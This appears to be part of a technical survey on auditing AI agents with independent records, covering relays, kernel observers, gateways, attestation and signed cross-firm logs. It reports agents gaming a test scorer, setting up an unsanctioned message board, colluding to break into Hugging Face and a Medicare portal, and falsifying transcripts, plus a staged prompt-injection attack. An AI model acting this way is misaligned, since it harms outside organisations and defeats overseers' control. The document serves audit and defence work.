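The argument holds even when everyone is honest. SWE-agent dropped its model's rejected replies, though no one had a motive to hide them. Sealing the log wouldn't have helped, because a hash chain can verify even when the entries are false. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write falsehoods as it ran, its chain still verified every time. They also had a language model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and it found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log but wrote it themselves, and the other thirteen kept no such log. The model had to quote a file and line for each verdict, and another vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

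An observer can be independent of the harness without being independent of the operator. If firm A installs a monitoring program on its own server, the program could catch an error like SWE-agent's. It would be much less useful to firm B, which has to take firm A's word that the program was running and that nobody edited its output. How much firm B can rely on an observer depends on where it runs and who controls that environment.

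### Between the harness and the model

A harness has to query the model, so an observer can run a relay that every query passes through. Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a closed network whose only exit was their relay, so the harness could not reach the model any other way. The relay recorded every request and reply, along with most tool results, because the harness passes those back to the model.

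For the laptop purchase, a relay would record the exact text of the model's request to order forty or fifty laptops, including any reply that the harness rejected and never saved. It would also record the full prompt, including details such as the prices that rival suppliers quoted. Firm A gives up far more privacy by using a relay than by sending a custodian a count and a fingerprint.

The relay misses the last tool result of a run, because the harness never sends it back to the model. In the purchase, that could be the bank's confirmation of the payment. The relay also can't verify text that the harness writes itself. Its record can show that the harness sent the model the text "the manager has approved", but not that the manager did approve. A harness can also give the model the same false information that it puts in the log. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed software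 test into a pass before the model saw it, so the relay's record contained the false result too. A separate record of the test program's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, revealed the change.

### At the operating system

That exit code came from an observer lower down in the machine. When an agent starts a program, opens a file or makes a network connection, it has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records these events using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It also attaches a probe to the encryption software that the harness uses, which captures the harness's messages to and from the model in plain text.

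AgentSight then tries to connect the two streams by checking whether the harness or one of its subprocesses performed the action, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply, and whether the reply contained the same file name, address or command. In one staged attack, instructions in a project's README file led a coding agent to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent read the file that lists the computer's user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and condensed 521 events into 37, which a second language model identified as an attack. A log inside the agent's framework might have shown only that a script ran successfully. One staged case is not enough to estimate how often the method would catch a real attack. Monitoring slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average.

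*AgentLoupe* (2026) does some of the matching inside the kernel. It gives each new prompt a number and attaches that number to the file, program and network events that follow, so nobody has to infer the connection afterwards. It works without a relay or any change to the agent. But it caps each captured piece of traffic at about 128 KiB, so a very long prompt may be cut off.

An observer at this level can see that an agent sent or received data, but not necessarily why it mattered. Sardianos and colleagues point out that agents influence each other through ordinary language, and kernel events don't show that one agent's message changed another's decision. Kernel events also don't cover work that a tool does on someone else's server.

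Zheng and colleagues describe their monitoring points as tamper-proof, which is fair if the threat is an agent with limited permissions. But Firm A's administrators control the kernel and could temporarily switch the monitor off.

### At a gateway

A gateway can record an agent's action directly. In Zhao's email case, the mail gateway computes the fingerprint of every attachment it delivers, instead of copying the fingerprint from the agent's log. An auditor can therefore compare the file recorded in the agent's log with the file the gateway delivered. A bank can do the same for payments. The gateway's record doesn't depend on which model or harness the agent used, or on whether the harness logged anything.

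But a gateway records only one kind of action and little of what led up to it. A document uploaded to a website, for example, doesn't pass through the mail server. Zhao concludes that even with all the records, an auditor can't establish that no action bypassed every recorded path. A gateway's independence also depends on who runs it. In Zhao's case, the firm's own IT staff export the mail log, so the log is independent of the agent but not of the firm, whereas Firm A's bank is independent of both.

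Figuera proposes a protocol, Sello, through which any outside service could act as a witness. It works in four steps:

1. The agent calls a service and presents an authorisation token. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
2. The service performs or refuses the action. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome and the fingerprints of the input and output.
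3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public append-only log.
4. The owner searches the log for receipts that match the token, checks their signatures and decrypts them.

If firm A's bank used Sello, neither the agent nor the company running it could forge the bank's receipt for the $50,000. Each receipt is 467 bytes and took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time to create. Figuera measured that time on a laptop with a simulated log, so it excludes network delays.

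Sello is less useful to firm B. Figuera designed it for an owner who doesn't trust the company running the agent, so only the owner can decrypt the receipts. Firm B could read the bank's receipt only if firm A chose to show it. Like Emirdag's records, the receipt would contain only a fingerprint of the payment instruction.

Figuera acknowledges other ways this can fail. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and the owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. A service could collude with the company running the agent and sign a false receipt. The log's operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass their checks. The more immediate obstacle is that, by Figuera's account, no service issues these receipts as of 2026 and services have little reason to start.

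### At the model provider

The company that hosts the model sees the same traffic as a relay, but from its own side of the connection. If it stores that traffic, it holds a second record that the operator can't alter, and nobody has to install an observer. Dai and colleagues requested the provider's copies of 708 model calls within 24 hours, and all of them matched the relay's record byte for byte.

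Coverage was worse for two other harnesses, which stream their requests. The provider returned copies of 72% of one harness's calls and 74% of the other's. Under a zero-retention agreement there may be no copies, and a dispute about a delivery could begin after the provider has deleted its copies. An operator who wants this evidence should therefore collect it routinely. If firm A sends some queries to a different provider, or to a model on its own hardware, the first provider will have no record of them.

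Like the relay, the provider receives only what the harness sends. The provider may also be the company that wrote the harness. OpenAI, for example, makes both Codex and the models behind it, so its copy of a Codex run would not come from a separate party.

### The laptop order seen from two places

Suppose that an observer at firm A's bank and another at its model provider both kept records on the day of the purchase.

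| Question | Bank | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Did firm A pay? | $50,000 to firm B, with the time | The model's request to pay |
| How many laptops did the agent order? | Nothing, unless the payment reference gives the number | The quantity and price in the model's tool call |
| What did firm B offer? | Nothing | Firm B's messages, as firm A's harness passed them on |
| What did the manager approve? | Nothing about the laptops | The harness's report of the click, if it sent one |

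If the provider's copy of the tool call reads "40 at $1,250", firm A can't plausibly claim that its agent ordered 50. The bank's record also shows that the payment went through, which the provider might not know if the run ended with that call.

If the provider's copy reads "50 at $1,000", the dispute is still open. The model's output specified fifty, but the harness could have sent an order for forty, or firm B could have misread the order it received. Neither observer monitored the connection between the two firms. Whatever the provider's copy shows, the manager's approval also remains unresolved, because neither observer monitored the screen.

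### HANSARD's five capture points

HANSARD, which Sardianos and colleagues published in August 2026, combines several of these positions in one reference architecture, a general blueprint that others could build from. It is designed for groups of agents, possibly from different companies, that pass work to each other. It places a witness, a program separate from the agents, at five points.

| Capture point | Example from the laptop purchase |
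|---|---|
| A query to the model | The model replies with a request to order laptops |
| A tool call | The harness sends the order to firm B |
| A message between agents | Firm B's sales agent makes an offer |
| A write to an agent's memory | The purchasing agent saves a note that firm B is an approved supplier |
| A delegation | The purchasing agent asks a second agent to make the payment |

The witnesses don't take instructions from the text they record, so a hidden command in a supplier's message shouldn't be able to switch them off. The witnesses, rather than the agent, label where each piece of text came from. They also record an agent's explanation of its own reasoning, but only as something the agent wrote, not as evidence of why it acted.

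Each witness numbers the entries in its channel and links them in a hash chain. Suppose the tool-call witness records a price search as entry 1, the order as entry 2 and the payment as entry 3. If someone removes the order, the numbering jumps from 1 to 3. The harness can't close the gap by renumbering, because the witness holds the signing key and continually publishes fingerprints of its log. The witness numbers everything that passes through its channel, whereas the operator's software in Emirdag's design numbers only the actions judged material.

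A gap in the witness's log can also trigger an alarm while the agents are still running. The gap is visible as soon as the next entry arrives, and the system can then hold a pending action until a person approves it. If entries are missing from the end of the log, nobody sees the gap until another entry arrives, although a fingerprint the witness has already published could still reveal the loss.

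Before the agents start work, the operator seals and publishes a readiness profile. It lists the channels that the witnesses cover, the channels that the operator knows they don't cover, the alarm settings, and how long the operator will keep the records. If firm A's profile lists tool calls as covered and the entry for the order is missing, firm A has to explain the gap. If the profile says that tool calls aren't recorded, firm B at least knew this from the beginning. The profile prevents an operator from deciding after a dispute what it had meant to record.

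The numbering doesn't reveal actions taken through a channel without a witness. If the purchasing agent changed its order through a web form that no witness covered, the tool-call entries would still run 1, 2, 3. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that an operator has to list its unwatched channels before it can claim a complete record. However, the operator can list only the channels it knows about. They also say that an agent can't bypass the five points "without failing to act at all", which seems too strong. An agent that can run commands could write a script and launch it with a single tool call. The witness would record the launch, but recording what the script did next would require an observer at the operating system.

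A dishonest witness could leave an entry unnumbered, and the design can't prevent this inside one organisation. It therefore requires each organisation to publish fingerprints of its own witnesses' logs and to disclose the contents only under legal process. A record from one witness supports a description of what that witness captured, but investigators may name a responsible party only when independent witnesses in different organisations agree and replays of the run also support the causal claim.

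Sardianos and colleagues call HANSARD "an architecture, not a system", and they report no test of it. They don't know whether watching all five points would be practical at the speed a business operates, or how much the witnesses would slow the agents down.

### Observers on the operator's own machines

HANSARD's witnesses keep their signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a region of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that this isolation protects the code and data inside even from the operating system and the hardware's owner. An observer could therefore run on firm A's server, next to the harness, without firm A being able to change the observer's records or sign with its key.

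Firm B would still need to know which program was running in there. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware platform about the software it has loaded, answers that question. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it to let people check that an agent's developer really ran an advertised safety filter. The same procedure would work for a recorder:

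1. As the program loads, the platform computes a fingerprint of its code, *m*.
2. The program takes an input *x*, produces an output *r* and computes a fingerprint of the two together, *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*).
3. The platform signs a document that contains *m* and *d*, using a key that the operator can't reach.
4. The reader computes the fingerprint of the published program and compares it with *m*, recomputes *d* from the input and output, and checks the signature against the platform's certificate.

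For firm A's recorder, *x* might be the model's reply asking for forty laptops, and *r* the log entry for that reply. If all the checks pass, firm B knows that the published recorder, not a doctored version, produced that entry from that reply.

Jin and colleagues tested the procedure on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They altered the filter's code, the signed document or the agent's response in 210 trials, and the checks caught every change. Running inside the protected environment made the filter and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. It also required a machine that cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as one that could run the agent normally. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a complete platform that takes a similar approach. Omega builds the agent's log in protected memory and sends the user the relevant part with each result.

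Attestation proves which code is running, but not that all of the agent's activity passes through that code. Firm A could run an attested recorder beside one copy of its purchasing agent and place the disputed order from a second copy on another machine. Every document from the first machine would be genuine, but none would show the order. To prevent this, the recipient has to accept only messages that come through the recorder. If firm A's bank accepted only payment instructions signed with a key that existed solely inside the recorder's attested environment, firm A couldn't pay from that account without using the recorder. This wouldn't cover the order or the negotiation.

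The program inside also depends on what reaches it from outside. Jin and colleagues suggest having it verify the identity of each server it contacts. A recorder that did this could show that a confirmation came from the real bank, not from a program at firm A impersonating the bank.

Attestation also doesn't reveal whether the agent was doing what its owner wanted. Otsuka and colleagues note that the environment will run a hijacked agent just as it would any other, because a hidden instruction changes the agent's behaviour without changing any code. This matters less for a recorder, which should capture the hijacked agent's actions along with everything else. A flaw in the recorder would be more serious. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent sharing the protected environment might exploit such a flaw to run its own commands and bypass the program meant to control it. They suggest letting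 the developer load only prompts, not executable code, into the environment.

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in this kind of hardware, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cautions that the evidence is only as strong as the implementation and its vendor. Jin and colleagues, for example, rely on Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Firm B may well trust Amazon more than it trusts firm A, since Amazon has no stake in the laptops.

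## Records matched between the organisations an agent deals with

Both organisations in a deal see what passes between them, so each can keep a record that the other can't edit. Firm B received the laptop order on its own machines, where firm A can't change it, and firm B can't change firm A's log. If someone can compare the two records, nobody needs a central monitor. Matching also means that firm B doesn't have to trust a cloud company's hardware, as it would with an attested recorder, and that firm A doesn't have to let an outsider read its prompts, as it would with a relay.

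The two firms have opposing interests, so their agreement is good evidence. Firm B gains nothing by confirming that it received an order for fifty laptops when it didn't. The comparison also exposes little private information, since each firm has already seen every message it would compare. A monitor that watched every firm's agents would keep records of all their prices and suppliers in one place, and anyone who broke into it could read them.

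Firm A and firm B already have ordinary logs, but the logs contradict each other, so each firm needs a record that the other firm signed.

### Signed orders and signed acknowledgements

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel worked out a method in *PeerReview* (2007), a system for networks of computers that different organisations run. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and signs its latest fingerprint whenever it sends one. With the three-entry log from the earlier example, in which the order was entry 2, the exchange would go like this:

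1. Firm A's harness logs the order for 40 laptops, which gives the fingerprint b71c. It sends firm B the order, the previous fingerprint (3fa9) and a signature over "entry 2, b71c".
2. Firm B hashes the order together with 3fa9, gets b71c, checks the signature and keeps it.
3. Firm B logs the order's arrival and replies with an acknowledgement, which includes a signature over its own new entry.
4. Firm A checks the acknowledgement in the same way and keeps it.

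Firm B can now prove that firm A sent the order, and firm A can prove that firm B received it. Each message also carries a signed checkpoint of the sender's log, so firm B could expose any later change to the order in firm A's log.

Firm B could refuse to acknowledge an order that it might later want to deny. Firm A would know only that no reply came, which could also mean a broken connection. PeerReview labels a machine "suspected" if it doesn't answer, and "exposed" only if there is proof that it misbehaved. A simpler remedy is for the purchasing agent to hold the payment until the acknowledgement arrives.

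PeerReview's method of checking a machine's behaviour suits AI agents less well. Other machines, acting as witnesses, feed the machine's recorded inputs to a clean copy of its software and check that it produces the recorded outputs. This requires software that always responds to the same input in the same way, but a model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. A witness could still test firm A's harness by treating the model's logged replies as inputs, but it would need the model provider's copy of those replies to check that the model gave them.

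If firm A's harness garbles the quantity before signing the order, both firms' records will agree on the wrong number.

### One identifier for the whole task

A busy purchasing agent might negotiate hundreds of deals in an hour, so anyone comparing records has to know which entries belong together. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an IETF working draft, propose a design with three layers:

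- Each participant records its own behaviour. The user's software records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and outside services record the requests that reach them.
- Each message carries a shared context, which includes an identifier for the whole task and a pointer to the event that led to this one. It can travel in the headers of ordinary web requests.
- Participants can add attestations, or register their records in an outside append-only log. This layer is optional.

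An auditor collects the records afterwards and joins those with the same identifier, without a central component to do the matching. Kuehlewind and Birkholz require a service to record each request as it arrived, not as the agent described it.

Their sample record for an action, filled in with invented values for the laptop purchase, would look roughly like this:

```
event_id          a-3
trace_id          laptops-7
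parent_id         b-1
actor             firm-a-buyer (agent)
on_behalf_of      manager-12 (user)
action            accept_offer, sent to firm B
delegation_chain  manager-12, firm-a-buyer
authorization     purchase, expires 17:00
```

The `parent_id` could settle the dispute. Suppose firm A's order didn't mention a quantity and read only "We accept your latest offer, total $50,000". An auditor pulls every entry marked `laptops-7` from both firms.

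| Event | Message | Firm A's record | Firm B's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-1 | Offer of 50 laptops at $1,000 | Received | Sent | Match |
| b-2 | Revised offer of 40 at $1,250 | No entry | Sent | No match |
| a-3 | Acceptance of "latest offer" | Sent, parent b-1 | Received, parent b-1 | Match |
| a-4 | Payment of $50,000 | Instruction sent to bank | Payment received from bank | Match |

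The missing entry may have an innocent explanation. The revised offer may never have arrived, or firm A's harness may have dropped it, as SWE-agent dropped its model's rejected replies. But firm B may also have invented the offer after the complaint. If firm B holds firm A's signed acknowledgement of b-2, the offer did arrive. Otherwise, firm B can't show that firm A ever saw the new terms.

Either way, both firms have the same signed acceptance, and its parent is b-1, the offer of fifty. Firm B could have noticed this before it shipped forty. If firm A did acknowledge b-2, the firms can still argue about what "latest" meant, but that dispute is much narrower than the original one.

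Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who collude across every role. For example, firms A and B could agree on a false price to deceive a tax office, and their records would still match.

The shared identifier also reveals things that separate records would not. If firm A asks six suppliers for quotes under `laptops-7`, any two that compare records learn that they are competing for the same order. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that the context shows outsiders roughly how large a task is, how its steps fit together and who took part earlier. They suggest giving each service a different identifier, encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it, or replacing the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code at the firm's boundary. Only firm A can link that code to the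 participants, so an auditor needs its cooperation to follow the chain, and the audit loses some of the independence that matching was supposed to provide.

### From the manager to the agent that pays

Matched records can show that firm A's agent placed an order. The bank certainly wants to know whether anyone with authority at firm A approved it, and firm B may also want to know.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The person's login produces a token that identifies them, and a second token describes the agent. A third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and specifies what the person allows the agent to do. Firm B could check all three before accepting the order.

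Agents also pass work to other agents. The manager might let the purchasing agent spend up to $50,000 on laptops today, and the purchasing agent might let a payment agent make one payment to firm B before 17:00. Otsuka and colleagues give the rule that each step may narrow the permissions but never widen them. If the payment agent tried to send $60,000, a bank that could see the chain of permissions would know that nobody at firm A had approved that much.

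Kuehlewind and Birkholz add a record for each handover, listing the giver, the receiver, the scope and the expiry time. Later participants may add to the chain but may not remove or reorder earlier names. Another type of record covers changes in permission. The manager's click would produce one, with the agent's permissions before and after the click and "user approval" as the cause. An auditor who reads these records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do when it accepted the offer.

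Little of this works across several steps today. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no deployed standard lets a recipient verify a chain of handovers. They describe AIMS, an IETF draft on agent identity management, as a more comprehensive plan. It covers an agent's whole life from enrolment and gives the agent credentials with two identities, but its security sections are still marked "TODO".

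Everyday practice is further behind. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use. If firm A's purchasing agent, its stock-control script and two engineers all use one key, firm B's log can show which key was used to place an order, but not who or what used it. Even a name of its own may not identify a single agent, because one configuration can run as thousands of copies at once. Otsuka and colleagues therefore distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running copy and the permission it holds. A matched record needs to identify at least the running copy and its permission, because a dispute concerns what one copy did under one permission.

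### Histories that follow an agent

Records are matched after a deal, but firm B might want to know beforehand how firm A's agent has treated other suppliers. It would learn this from a trust record, which could be a registry entry, a history of past deals or a score that the agent carries from one organisation to the next. Matched records are a suitable source for a trust record because a history built from entries that both sides signed is harder to fake than a set of testimonials.

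Companies have started selling parts of this. Otsuka and colleagues mention Vouched, which adapts banks' customer identity checks, and HUMAN Security, which helps websites tell authorised agents from malicious bots. They find that products in this market use incompatible credentials and rely on different authorities to vouch for them. A good history in one system may therefore be useless in another.

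A bad history is also easy to shed. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models communities in which anyone can freely take a new name. Members have to treat every newcomer with suspicion, because the newcomer could be a known cheat under a new name, which disadvantages honest newcomers. The problem is worse with agents, because an operator can copy one and rename the copy in seconds. Friedman and Resnick suggest an intermediary that issues each person a single name they can't replace. For agents, the obvious equivalent is to attach the history to firm A, which can't re-register as easily as it can relabel a program. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents have no legal personality and take their identity from a person or organisation that has one.

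Raters can also cheat together. Ten shell companies that each trade once with each of the other nine would produce 45 real transactions and 90 glowing ratings, all with valid signatures. Requiring a signed transaction behind each rating adds only the cost of some trivial purchases to this fraud. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) weights each rating by the rater's own standing and gives a few members trusted status from the start. A closed circle of shells then gains little from its members' praise for one another. But somebody has to choose the trusted members, so the system still needs a central authority, though with a smaller role.

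A history may also stop being relevant while its signatures remain valid. Suppose firm A's agent has completed 500 purchases without a complaint, and on Monday the firm switches it to a new model. The score is still 500 out of 500, but no supplier has dealt with the agent running the new model. Changing the agent's instructions could have a similar effect, and Otsuka and colleagues warn that configuration changes alter an agent's behaviour between the time it enrols and the time it acts. A registry could restart the count whenever the model or instructions change, but operators change these often, so most agents would then have short histories and firm B would again have to judge firm A instead of its agent. A score might still be useful for small purchases, where a mistake would lose the supplier little.

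### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their records

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was a practical test of matching. Hugging Face and the operator each had records of the same events, but neither knew at first that the other's records were relevant.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by a system of autonomous agents. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and had reported the matter to law enforcement. It didn't know which model drove the agents, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company didn't know who was responsible either.

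According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Nothing yet connected this activity to Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July. The agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, an internal store of software packages. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

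| Where the evidence was | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own systems | The intruders' actions, and which credentials the company had to replace |
| The account at Organization 1 | Files with Hugging Face credentials in them |
| OpenAI's research systems | The alert of 19 July, and the evaluation run behind it |
| An outside code sandbox that the agents used | Logs of the commands they ran |

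The sandbox logs were mainly useful for reconstructing the attack afterwards. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the sandbox logs and compared them with its own server logs. It used an AI model to decipher most of the commands that the agents had encrypted.

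This supports keeping separate records, particularly outside the operator's systems. Hugging Face's logs recorded the attack independently of the transcripts the agents had tried to alter.

However, firm B's record is beyond firm A's reach only while firm A's agent stays out of firm B's servers. OpenAI reports that its agents gained full control of at least one Hugging Face production machine and administrator-level access to a cluster of others. Access like that could let an intruder edit or delete logs kept there, so firm B also has reason to keep checkpoints somewhere else.

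The match relied on a few stolen passwords and an account name that turned up in both investigations. It used none of the designs described above, since there was no shared identifier, signed request or delegation chain. The agents had logged in with other Hugging Face users' credentials, including 14 that one agent found in a public dataset, so the account names in the logs would have pointed to the wrong people. They also sent some requests through other companies' services.

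If each request had carried an identifier, the two companies could have looked it up when they first spoke on 17 July. But an agent that is breaking into a system has little reason to attach one. OpenAI's network could have added identifiers automatically, but these agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory to get around OpenAI's network controls. Identifiers and grants work best for agents that behave roughly as their operators intend. To guard against other agents, a service can refuse requests that carry no valid identity, though this wouldn't have stopped agents that had found other people's working credentials.

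### Medicare files that nobody missed

Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken in. The Australian government did not notice a smaller breach a few weeks earlier.

On 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these events based on emails and messages tabled in parliament.

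| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

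Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed its own records after the Hugging Face attack. It then waited about four weeks before emailing an address for public security tips. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he accepts that this was wrong and that it is better to tell people what is known, even if it is incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

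Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed the breach. Matching depends on somebody having a reason to compare two records, and nobody on the Australian side had one for nearly twelve weeks. Even a perfect log of the agent's requests on the Medicare server would not have helped if nobody had read it.

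After the email arrived, the agency's staff confirmed one part of OpenAI's account, that the vulnerability existed, with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them. This showed that an agent could have got in, but not what it had taken. OpenAI said in the email that its own review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. It also offered supporting evidence, but it selected that evidence itself, so it was still the only source on what its agent had done. An independent check would need the portal's logs, or traces left on the server. The government began a forensic investigation with the help of the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency.

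OpenAI has told many organisations besides Services Australia about security incidents involving its agents. By October, according to Information Age, it had informed more than 100 worldwide and was using about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of its records for more incidents, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. Few of those organisations could afford a search on that scale. They wouldn't need one if OpenAI gave them the time and source address of each request, because they could then find the matching entries in their own logs, provided they had kept them.

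## Investigators with access inside the company

Hugging Face couldn't tell from the commands it recovered why OpenAI's agents had wanted to break in during a cybersecurity test. Outside investigators who read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The obvious guess had been that they wanted to steal the answers.

People who favour inside access argue that logs alone do not explain why an agent acted as it did. Suppose the records in the laptop dispute prove that firm A's agent accepted forty laptops after the manager had asked for fifty. An investigator inside firm A could ask an engineer whether the agent's instructions favoured closing deals quickly, then rerun the negotiation with different instructions to see whether the agent still accepted too few. If the fault lay in the model, the investigator would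 need to examine how its developer trained it, which neither firm can do.

Inside access also lets outsiders test a company's safeguards before anything goes wrong. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported on a three-week stress test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, ran the test and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone with only the system's logs would have seen what it caught, but not what it could miss.

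### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed public example of this approach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried it out without payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they did it.

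They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening. The plan was for two days. OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and another two on 15 August, after they had raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions had the agents received?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
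- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions METR proposed for such inquiries in a post published the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of an improvised message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run. The agents had set up the board without permission and used it to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

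The return visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. To test how complete the collection was, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so the collection covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

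### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many had impossible tasks, because the software they were supposed to break into couldn't be exploited in the way the test required. They looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for other agents in OpenAI's internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

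Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They didn't submit these answers, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped to learn more about this check from files on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past a safeguard that didn't exist. Investigators could not have learned this from Hugging Face's logs, because the explanation depended on what the agents believed and how OpenAI had configured the test.

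Reading the agents' reasoning also helped to rule out a simple misunderstanding as the reason they joined the attack. Agents often recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part.

The investigators also corrected at least one mistake on their return visits. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and they had first taken it for a stage of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. That agent had organised much of the cheating and, while active, had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

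### Using a model to read the transcripts

The three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review in six days, too many to read themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description, the copy summarising the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to review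 the case, suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem because other agents on the board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but say they aren't confident they would have noticed. They still think the method was worthwhile, because nobody could have covered this much material by hand in the time available. Their conclusions are most reliable where a person read the original messages or a check such as the 100-message sample supports them. Accounts of individual agents' behaviour that came only from the model's summaries deserve more caution.

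The transcripts themselves were not entirely reliable either, since the agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of them.

### Dates, questions and redactions

OpenAI chose the inquiry's period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. OpenAI had already said publicly that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators could not look into either. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix them and the quality of its own investigation.

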